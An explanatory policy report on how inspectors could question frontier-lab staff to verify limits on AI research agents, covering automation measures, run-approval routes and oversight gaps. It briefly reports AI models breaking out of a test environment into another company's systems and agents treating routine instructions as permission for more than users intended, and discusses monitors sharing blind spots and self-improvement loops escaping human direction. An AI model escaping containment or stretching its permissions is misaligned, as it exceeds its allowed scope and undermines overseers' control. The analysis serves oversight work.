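# What AI Lab Staff Could Tell Inspectors About the Use of Research Agents

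## What inspectors would be checking, and why they would ask people

A research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of AI research, such as writing code, launching experiments and analysing results, with limited human direction. The leading AI companies, known as frontier labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they use these agents to help build the agents' successors. During 2026, lab executives, lab employees and some legislators began to call for a way to slow this work, or at least to keep it to a pace that people can follow. If governments ever agree on limits, inspectors will have to check that the labs comply. They could read a lab's records and question its staff. Testimony is what a staff member tells an inspector, either in an interview or in a written answer.

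These calls stem from a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, after a long period in which humans drove every step. Anthropic says recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions expect.

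In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to a company figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The same paper quotes OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. These figures measure different things, and all of them come from the labs. People did not necessarily give each of the 30,000 agents its assignment, because agents also hand work to other agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents delegating dozens of tasks to sub-agents.

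### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a team wants to know whether stricter filtering of web text would make its next model better at mathematics. (The example is invented, but the steps are ordinary ones.)

People still mostly make the first decision, which is whether the question is worth the computing time. Next, someone has to design the experiment by choosing how many versions of the filter to compare, how large a test model to train on each, and what result would count as success. The division of this design work between people and agents is changing. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

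Then an agent writes the filter, applies it to the text and writes the script that trains the test models. This kind of work is now common. Agents write most of the research code at frontier labs, and they generate and filter data for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

The script now has to go to the lab's cluster, the pool of AI chips that its researchers share. A run is one execution of a training job or experiment. If the agent submits the job itself, it is an agent-launched run, whether or not a person approved it. The researcher may have approved this particular job, or may have told the agent on Monday to try whatever settings it liked until Friday and not thought about it since.

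When the runs finish, an agent tests the resulting models and writes up the findings. Agents also produce some of the test material, and other agents may check the write-up before any person sees it. Finally, a person reads a summary and decides whether to use the new filter in the next big training run. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make consequential go/no-go decisions like this one, typically senior people such as chief scientists and chief executives.

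A person may have been involved in this experiment only at the start and the end. Or they may have spent two afternoons challenging the agent's design, rejected its first plan and read every line of the analysis. Either way, the lab ends up with code, a few finished runs and a result, but an inspector would need to tell the two cases apart.

### What an agreement might restrict

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary from August, lists unusually concrete rules that governments could adopt. They could restrict autonomous AI research, cap how long agents may work alone, and bar agents from high-stakes actions such as starting training runs or authorising the release of a model. Inspectors could monitor how much computing power a lab uses to run its own models internally, which is roughly the computing power available to its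 agents. Governments could also limit post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model in particular skills and behaviour.

Rules like these are easy to state but hard to apply, because much of what they forbid depends on what the people working with the AI were doing. The restriction on autonomous research is one example. Researchers already grade automation on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the step called "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At the next step, "AI leads", they complete most of the task from a high-level request while humans supervise, correct course and approve the output. If a treaty allowed the lower step and banned the higher one, whether a lab had complied would depend on how closely its staff directed the agents as they worked.

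A cap on how long agents can work alone has a similar gap. It would need to specify whether the clock restarts when an employee glances at a screen after six hours and types "continue". A ban on agents starting runs would need to define human approval, including whether a researcher can give permission on Monday for the whole week. The AI Frontiers essay leaves these terms undefined, which is reasonable in a discussion of feasibility, but an inspector could not work without definitions.

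No such agreement exists, only proposals, most of them a few months old. In September a New York State Assembly (2026) letter called on all frontier labs to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each lab commit to common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and weighing the measure's advantages against its drawbacks.

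Inspectors would need much less from interviews to check a limit on loss than to check the rules on agents, because loss is a property of the model, whoever or whatever built it. For the same reason, they could not tell from the loss whether people were in charge of building the model, and Kaplan says the purpose of the exercise is to avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

With no agreement in force, no inspector has a right under one to interview anybody. Domestic rules do not obviously fill the gap. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed legal frameworks largely stop short of making labs disclose specific information about how much they have handed over to agents, or involve government assessors in judging it. (They are arguing for a disclosure standard, so they have a reason to stress the gap.)

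Labs already let outsiders in by invitation. The most recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped from the assessment's scope midway. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. That would be a large step, though Anthropic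 could later withdraw the access.

### Proposals that would have inspectors question staff

The August commentary calls its scheme whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would give each other's inspectors broad physical access to their frontier labs, and read-only access to corporate communications, work logs, code repositories and data on chip use. The inspectors would sort jobs by the computing power they used and audit the largest to see whether those served research into more capable models. They would also work on site alongside staff.

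AI Frontiers gives interviews one sentence, saying that inspectors could question employees about their work, as they do at nuclear power plants and banks. It doesn't specify which employees, whether they would have to answer, whether a manager or company lawyer could sit in, or what an inspector should do when an employee's answer contradicts a log. The scheme relies on records for its assurance and treats questioning as one more thing an on-site inspector could do.

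The obvious objection is that inspections would expose trade secrets. The commentary concedes that labs would become transparent to auditors from a rival country, but replies that the secrets leak anyway, through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, instead assume that states will insist on secrecy even for very sensitive uses of AI, and ask what could still be verified. Under that assumption, they judge rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today, though about five years of serious work on special hardware could change that. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Whole-lab inspection is possible now because it gives up the secrecy that the hardware is meant to protect. Interviews give up secrecy too, since a researcher who explains an experiment properly will often reveal the idea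 behind it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. One is an inspection of the developer, in which a team reviews code, audits documents and training transcripts, and holds semi-structured interviews with "key personnel". The interviewers cover a fixed set of topics but can follow up on the answers, and they aim to draw out concerns about security.

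Wasil and colleagues see a second use for interviews. A government bent on cheating could stop employees from contacting the verifying body, physically or digitally, which would make a whistleblower hotline useless. Regular face-to-face interviews would give every employee a chance to speak without having to get a message out. This is a good argument, and it affects whom inspectors should interview. If they meet only the people who have asked to see them, the meeting itself will identify the informant.

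The paper doesn't specify who counts as key personnel, how many of them an inspector should see, or how to test their answers. It also dates from a time when inspectors would have been looking for a training run above some threshold of computing power. It mentions rules against using AI for AI research that could trigger uncontrolled development, but only as a subject for future work. An interview designed to find a hidden training run would need different questions if inspectors could see every run but were unsure who had been directing it.

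Wasil and colleagues credit the researcher Mauricio Baker with suggesting regular interviews. Later work on verification has given staff a larger role. One design from 2025 combines six largely independent approaches, with enough overlap that one failure need not defeat the whole system. Some rely on security features inside AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on personnel, including through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies in that design do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat. Whistleblowing is also limited as a check on research agents, because it depends on somebody recognising wrongdoing and deciding to report it. A researcher who lets an agent queue its own jobs all week may see nothing to report, but an interviewer could still learn about it by asking how the week went.

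There is a little evidence on whether staff would want any of this, though it concerns only their general attitude. On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The published text carried 1,171 signatures, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The text was published soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

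The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of one later, with a third party's support. The statement also does not mention inspections or interviews. It can reasonably be read as a sign that some staff, including very senior ones, would welcome checks of this general kind, but it does not show how they would behave if a foreign inspector interviewed them.

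### The records, and what they leave to ask

An inspector who arrived at a frontier lab would find no shortage of material. AI Frontiers reports that most AI companies even record employees' screens and keystrokes, to produce training data and to help with automation. The main kinds of record are these:

- Agent transcripts: the running text of an agent's instructions, commands and output.
- Job submissions: entries in the cluster's scheduling system for each request to use chips.
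- Code history: every saved change to the lab's code, with the account that made it.
- Approvals: sign-offs on runs, spending or releases, in a form, a ticket or a click.
- Messages: email and workplace chat among staff, and between staff and agents.
- Monitoring alerts: flags that automated monitors raise when an agent's behaviour looks harmful.

These vary in how much they can prove, but the first difficulty is their volume. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues assembled from the company's reports. Inspectors could use AI systems to do the reading. AI Frontiers suggests either the lab's own agents or trusted outside ones, but the lab's own would be a strange choice because the inspectors would be there to examine those agents' conduct.

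Staff can shorten an inspector's search. A researcher can point to the three projects where agents run unattended, which would otherwise take weeks to find. Staff may also know of work that never entered the archive. Wasil and colleagues list ways a developer might defeat an inspection, such as concealing code or moving the work to an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. If the work had moved, even a perfect search of the registered lab's files would find nothing, but the remaining staff might well have noticed that their colleagues were gone. Even complete logs would record more about what happened on the machines than about whether the person who clicked "approve" had read anything first.

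Staff do not see everything either, and the scale of agent work limits what they can report. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their agents. Somebody who supervises many agents knows what they asked for, looked at and accepted, but may know no more than the inspector about what the agents did in between. It therefore makes sense to ask people mainly about what they themselves did, saw or decided, and to treat their estimates of everything else with more caution.

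Within that limit, testimony could help to answer three questions of fact:

1. How much of the research do agents do, and how closely do people direct it?
2. Who approves the runs that agents start, and what does that person look at before approving?
3. Which working habits leave no trace in the lab's records?

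## How much of the research agents do

If an inspector asked a researcher at a frontier lab how much of their work agents do, the researcher could truthfully answer "nearly all of it", "about a quarter" or "none of it from start to finish". The answer depends on whether the researcher is thinking of code, of tasks or of whole projects. An inspector who wants a usable answer has to pick a measure first, and there are four main ones:

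- Code share: the percentage of the code merged into a lab's codebase that agents wrote. (To merge code is to add it to the shared version that everyone builds on.)
- Task share: the percentage of research tasks at each step of the six-step automation scale, whose levels are numbered AL0 to AL5.
- Agent workdays per human workday: the total time agents spend running, converted into eight-hour days and divided by the days that staff work.
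- Hours by activity: how researchers divide their own week between writing code, directing agents, reading what agents produce, meeting colleagues and so on.

Researchers know firsthand their own hours and how closely they directed the work on their own tasks, but not what share of the whole lab's code agents write or how long its agents run in total. The lab can calculate both figures from its own systems, and a researcher who quotes either one is probably repeating what the company announced.

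### Code share and running time

A lab can easily produce a figure for its code share, the share of its code written by AI, but the figure reveals little about who is in charge of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's code share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% by May 2026. By November it had passed 90%. Because it has little room left to rise, a lab could go from close human direction to almost none while its code share rose only from 92% to 97%.

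The volume of code is also a poor guide to how much of the research agents do. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of little value.

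Thomas Kwa of METR has examined what the eightfold figure implies for researchers, and his answer depends on how much of their time they used to spend coding. The discussion of his analysis includes a strict case in which every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work (reading, planning, interpreting results), and each used to take half the researcher's time. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code. In general, code output could grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of time that coding used to take. For output to grow eightfold, s would have to be at least seven-eighths, which is a high share for someone whose job is research.

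So either agents are writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or projects don't need fixed proportions of coding and other work, and probably both are true. Kwa says his modelling assumptions are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. But the calculation shows that an inspector can't interpret a lab's code figures without knowing how its researchers spend their hours.

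The ratio of agent workdays to human workdays has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how closely people supervise the agents. OpenAI's latest figure is 5.7. An agent that ran all week without a break would log 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour days, against its user's five, for a ratio of 4.2. A ratio of 5.7 could therefore mean that each researcher has five or six agents running during office hours and checks on them constantly, or that each has between one and two agents running day and night, mostly with nobody watching. A cap on how long agents may work alone might permit the first arrangement but not the second.

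The number of agent workdays also depends on whether time spent waiting counts as running. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If a lab counted that waiting as work, around four-fifths of its agent workdays would be idle time.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by counting tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. This does not mean that researchers did 50 times as much research, or that agents did 98% of it.

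### The automation scale and the task list

Task share comes closer to what an agreement would regulate, because it depends on how people and agents divide the work. The six-step scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy by their tasks and skills. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but it is too coarse to measure task share in AI research. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

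Epoch AI therefore drew up a list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. They fall into six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. Each category has subcategories, so "running", for example, divides into monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI tried to split tasks whose parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

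The table shows how one task, finding out why a training run has slowed down, might look at each level. The examples are invented, but the levels are Epoch AI's.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | None | A researcher reads the logs and finds the fault alone. |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
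| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An agent plots the logs. The researcher works out the cause and checks the plots. |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | The researcher names three possible causes. An agent tests each one, and the researcher decides which to pursue and how to fix it. |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | The researcher types "find out why this run is slow and fix it", corrects the agent once and approves the fix. |
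| AL5, autonomous | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the slowdown, fixes it and restarts the run. The researcher may read about it later. |

The AL4 example resembles a real incident at Anthropic. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Anthropic reports that Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

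For an inspector, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is the most important one on the scale, and it is hard to see in a transcript. Suppose a researcher spends the morning at a whiteboard with a colleague, rules out four explanations and then types a single line asking an agent to test the fifth. The transcript contains a short request followed by hours of agent activity, which looks like AL4, but AL3 would be fairer because the person made the important decisions. An inspector could also make the opposite mistake, since a transcript full of human messages looks like close direction even if the person only typed "continue" each time.

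Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It rated how far it thought current AI systems automate each task in general, rather than how much of the task they did for a particular team. The list also describes research as people do it. Agents may not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, if they have other ways to share results. A lab could then report that agents led a falling share of memo-writing when the real change was that it no longer needed memos.

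### What the labs have published

According to Anthropic's published September measurements, as Pistillo and colleagues quote them, more than 90% of its AI research and development work was at "AI collaborates" (AL3) or above on this scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Pistillo and colleagues take the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, which the company reported, to mean that it is increasingly handing agents high-level decisions such as safety assessments. The figure alone doesn't show this, because an agent that leads a debugging job also counts toward the 26%. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that labs have handed over decision-making less than any other part of the work.

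A share of "work" also needs a unit, such as the number of tasks, the time those tasks would have taken a person, or the computing power they used. Twenty-six per cent would be a different finding under each. An inspector repeating the measurement would first have to choose a unit and then decide who assigns the grades.

OpenAI has published more about how long agents work and less about their autonomy. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, in November, put the figure at 5.7. These are averages, and use varies widely between researchers. In August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI per day at public prices, while those at the 90th percentile used more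 than $7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

OpenAI uses the word "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A lab that used the word only for people who design experiments could report a quite different ratio for the same amount of agent activity. OpenAI also says that its metrics cover most, but not all, of its agent use.

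OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown further, technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This fits the expectations of researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), who judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. However, a count of tokens is bound to understate planning, because choosing next month's research question may take one sentence and writing the code to answer it may take 10,000 lines.

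OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded. An AI classifier read researchers' sessions with their agents and judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. In the November data, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, as Udinmwen reports. They did well at checking training runs (79%) but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model to produce answers. Researchers could often say how the uncertain cases turned out, such as whether an agent's plausible analysis went unused or changed the next training run.

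Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese labs appear to have published nothing comparable. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's labs, the inspectors would have some idea of what normal use of agents looks like at OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have no such baseline for the Chinese labs, where interviews might give them their first picture of how people work with agents. OpenAI uses the same task list as Anthropic but reports success rates instead of automation levels. Pistillo and colleagues note that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making labs report automation levels. This would make comparisons easier.

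### Studies that asked the staff

Two studies have combined lab data with interviews, as an inspector would. In one, conducted in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people in depth and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. These methods work well together because a survey reaches many people with little effort, interviews reveal what they meant by their answers, and transcripts record what they asked the agents to do. But the staff were talking to their employer about its own product, and no penalty was at stake. The findings are also dated, because the delegation that now worries governments had barely begun. Even six months after the survey, Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's research.

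The other study is METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, which used internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping its researchers. AI working without people could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life". That phrase is vague, but it is the kind of early warning that a count of code or workdays would miss. METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw but had to leave out had several plausible interpretations.

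Neither study asked staff about their time in a way that would show an inspector what people still do. OpenAI's November report does have a section on how its researchers spend their time, and Wilmers and colleagues describe a shift at Anthropic towards "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of agents. This shift is worth following because it may change how much people direct the research. Researchers who stop writing code and spend the hours challenging their agents' plans are still directing it. If they use the hours to start more agents instead, each agent gets less direction, although the researchers may be just as busy.

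### One team's week

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A team of six works on filtering web text for the next model's training data. It has five lines of research, each with ten tasks this week. A line of research consists of the tasks that lead from one question to a decision about the answer.

| Measure | Count for the week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Agents wrote 23,000 of 25,000 merged lines | 92% |
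| Tasks at AL3 or above | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Tasks that agents led (AL4) | 13 of 50 | 26% |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 171 against 30 | 5.7 |
| Lines of research that agents led throughout | 0 of 5 | none |

All five results are true, so a newspaper could truthfully report that AI does 92% of the team's work, and the team's manager could truthfully reply that people direct every project.

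The 2,000 lines that people wrote include a twelve-line change to how the filter scores mathematical text, and most of the week's experiments are testing that change. The agents' 23,000 lines include 9,000 lines of useful but routine automated tests. Code share counts every line equally, so the twelve lines barely affect it.

The 26% depends just as much on the unit. Suppose the 13 tasks that agents led were mostly small ones, such as restarting failed jobs and redrawing charts, and would have taken a person 20 hours in total. If all fifty tasks would have taken 300 hours, agents led less than 7% of the work measured in hours.

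The six people worked a total of 240 hours: 85 reading and checking what agents had produced, 50 in meetings and choosing what to do next, 45 writing instructions for agents, 35 interpreting results, 15 watching runs and 10 writing code. An inspector could learn more from this breakdown than from the code share, because it shows that people still had time to direct the work. It would be more worrying if they had spent only five hours reading and checking the agents' output.

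None of the six would know the 92% or 5.7 figures without looking them up. But each could describe their own tasks, and from those six descriptions an inspector could work out most of the task figures and all of the hours.

### How an average can hide an automated line

In that week, agents led three tasks on each of three lines of research and two on each of the other two, for a total of 13 out of 50, or 26%. If the agents had instead led all ten tasks on one line, one task on each of three others and none on the last, the team would still report 26%. But agents would then be carrying out one line of research from question to conclusion, with people only supervising and approving.

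Pistillo and colleagues call this a closed loop, and they recommend that labs flag every line of research in which all tasks are at AL4 or above. They worry that such a line can produce effectively automated improvements even while people remain involved in most of the lab's work. If the research were about how to train better research agents, its results could be used directly to improve the agents that continue it. A restriction on autonomous research is meant to catch this situation, and a lab-wide average would be nearly useless for detecting it.

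In a large lab the dilution is far greater. In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, though the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the research was not fully automated, but it is the best documented case of something close.

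Eight hundred agent-hours is a tiny amount at today's scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, enough to use 800 agent-hours in under two minutes. A project of that size could be fully automated without visibly changing any company-wide percentage.

The people on a research project would know how much of it the agents did. Whoever started the project knows whether they chose the question or accepted one that an agent suggested, and whether they ever changed the plan. They could tell an inspector this without understanding the agents' work. One Anthropic employee, describing the days when everything breaks, told the company, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That employee would struggle to explain the technical details but could clearly describe how little they had been directing the work.

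Inspectors may learn less about a researcher's work from colleagues than they once could. At OpenAI, researchers now take many of their technical problems to agents instead of to other teams. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, and a team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* regrets the loss of small favours between colleagues, which had created "a little mutual awareness". When researchers had to ask each other for help, they learned what their colleagues were doing. An inspector who could once have heard about an unusual project from many of the staff may now have to find the one or two people who run it.

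At AL5, there may be no people taking part in the research. The closest thing to a witness would then be the person who started the agents or whoever is responsible for the computing power they use.

### Questions for each measure

Inspectors should ask researchers about particular pieces of work and do the counting themselves, rather than ask for percentages. People are poor at estimating percentages, and the lab's systems can supply several of them directly.

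For code share, the inspector should take the figure from the code history and ask the researcher what it leaves out:

- When did you last write code yourself, and why didn't you give it to an agent?
- What did your agents write this week that nobody merged?

Staff could tell inspectors how much code they still write themselves. One Anthropic employee reported going about five months without writing any. Staff could also describe their experimental scripts, which a researcher may run once and delete, so that they are never counted in the share of code written by agents.

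For automation levels, the inspector should go through the researcher's last few finished tasks in order, so that the researcher can't pick the flattering ones:

- What exactly did you ask the agent to do?
- What had you already decided before you asked?
- What did you change or reject before you accepted the result?

The inspector should then assign the grade. A researcher who knows that AL3 is legal and AL4 is not has an obvious reason to say "collaborates", and even an honest researcher may use the word differently from a colleague.

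For agent workdays, the total should come from the lab, along with a statement of whether it includes waiting time and sub-agents. The researcher can explain how the hours were spread:

- How many agents did you leave running when you stopped work yesterday?
- When did you next look at what they had done?

For hours by activity, a recent and ordinary day is the best place to start:

- What did you do yesterday, from when you started work to when you stopped?
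- How much of the time you spent on agents' work went on reading it, and how much on starting something new?

To find a fully automated line of research, the inspector should follow one project from beginning to end:

- Who or what chose the question, designed the experiments, ran them and decided what the results meant?
- When did a person last change the plan, and what did they change?
- Is there a project near yours where nobody has changed the plan for a month?

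## Who approves the runs that agents start

Before a job can run on a lab's cluster, a person, rule or program has to allow it. The lab could truthfully report that a person had approved every run in the web-filtering experiment whether the researcher approved each test run separately or approved the whole week's runs on Monday. An inspector therefore needs to find out how the lab gave permission, and whether the person who gave it decided what to run or accepted a decision already made.

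### Five routes to a launch

Labs have published little about how they authorise agents' jobs on their clusters. Researchers' proposals for tracking automation and the permission settings of labs' coding agents suggest five main routes to authorisation.

| Route | How it works | Who knows it firsthand | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each launch | The agent prepares a job and waits for a person to say yes | The person who said yes | An approval with a name and a time, which inspectors can match to one job |
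| Standing approval | A person gives permission once, and it covers many later runs | The person who gave it, who may know nothing about the individual runs | An instruction in a transcript or a line in a settings file, perhaps months old |
| Compute budget | The agent may start any run that fits within an allowance of chip time | The manager who set the allowance | A budget entry and a running total of chip time |
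| Automated reviewer | A program, often an AI model, checks each proposed action and allows or blocks it | The staff who wrote its rules and granted exceptions | The program's decisions and, if the lab kept them, the rules in force that day |
| Another agent | An agent that supervises others approves a run that one of them proposes | Possibly nobody. The nearest witness is whoever started the supervising agent | Messages between agents, and a job under some person's account |

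A single run can pass through several kinds of approval. Suppose a manager gives a team's agents a weekly allowance of chip time, and a researcher tells one agent to run whatever it needs to get a filter working. That agent starts four sub-agents and approves a run that one of them proposes, and an automated reviewer lets the job through. The manager may assume that the researcher looks at individual runs, while the researcher may assume that the reviewer would catch anything odd. The engineer who set up the reviewer may have written rules only against deleting data and leaking secrets, because deciding which experiments are worthwhile is the researchers' job. Each could truthfully tell an inspector that controls were in place. The inspector would have to talk to all three to learn that none of them had considered whether this run should happen.

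The wording of a standing approval can leave unclear which runs it covers. For example, "Run whatever you need to get the filter working" doesn't specify whether the agent may start a run ten times larger than any so far, or carry on once the filter works. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission for more than their users meant. Inspectors should therefore ask the person what they thought they had approved, before showing them the list of runs that followed.

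Automated reviewers block only what somebody has defined as risky. Pistillo and colleagues point out that users can change which categories of action such a tool blocks and can add exceptions, and that the companies warn against relying on these tools to guarantee security. Engineers who have never seen the experiments may be the best witnesses to this kind of approval. An exception that one of them added in March to stop the reviewer blocking a harmless job could still be letting jobs through in December.

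If one agent approves another's run, inspectors may have no human decision to ask about. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. An agent that approves runs may also share blind spots with the agent that starts them, especially if both are copies of the same model.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that a lab keep a permission list. For each kind of action, such as starting a training run or changing production code, the list would state how much human review an agent needs by default and any important exceptions. They judge this fairly feasible, since a lab that uses agents has already had to decide what they may do. They also warn that practice may differ from the list, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. An inspector could bring the list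 to an interview and ask when the researcher last got an exception, who granted it and how long that took.

### Whose name and whose choice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who could pursue any of several projects. At least one project would be a disaster, so neither would pick at random. The boss has a probability E of finding out which project she prefers, and E rises with her effort. The subordinate has a probability e of finding out which he prefers. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, she approves what he proposes, because on average it is better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the choice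 with probability (1 − E) × e, although the boss has the formal authority throughout.

Suppose an AI agent works under a researcher, and every run that goes ahead is recorded under her name. She looks into one proposed run in ten closely enough to know what she would have chosen, and the agent has a worked-out proposal nine times in ten. She then makes the choice in 10% of cases, and the agent makes it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the other 9%, neither has anything to propose.

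The model also explains why she investigates so few proposals. If her own favourite run is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, then investigating gains her (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, she gains 0.55B by investigating if the agent has a good proposal half the time (e = 0.5), but only 0.19B if it has one 90% of the time (e = 0.9). So she checks less as the agent improves because she has less to gain. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and a researcher with six agents waiting for answers faces both.

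In the model, the boss knows how closely the subordinate's interests match her own, but labs cannot guarantee that their AI agents want what the staff want. A researcher may therefore put α at 0.9 when it is much lower, and her approvals would look the same either way. Aghion and Tirole also find that leaving real authority with subordinates encourages initiative, because people show more of it when the boss seldom overrules them. An AI agent doesn't obviously need that encouragement, so this argument for seldom overruling subordinates is weaker in a lab.

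Even a careful approver may choose only from the runs the agent shows her. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the everyday example of a recruiter working from an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision, but the system has already selected which candidates get attention. Similarly, an agent that offers a researcher three possible runs has already excluded others she could have considered.

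The rules for refusing a run also matter. The law professor Thomas Smith, whose essay appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), considers advice that is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. Following such advice is often rational in each case, but Smith argues that if an institution asks for reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation, years of sound decisions to follow it may erode the abilities that human control depends on. An inspector should want to know if a researcher can approve a run with a click but has to write a paragraph to refuse one.

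### A trial with coin flips

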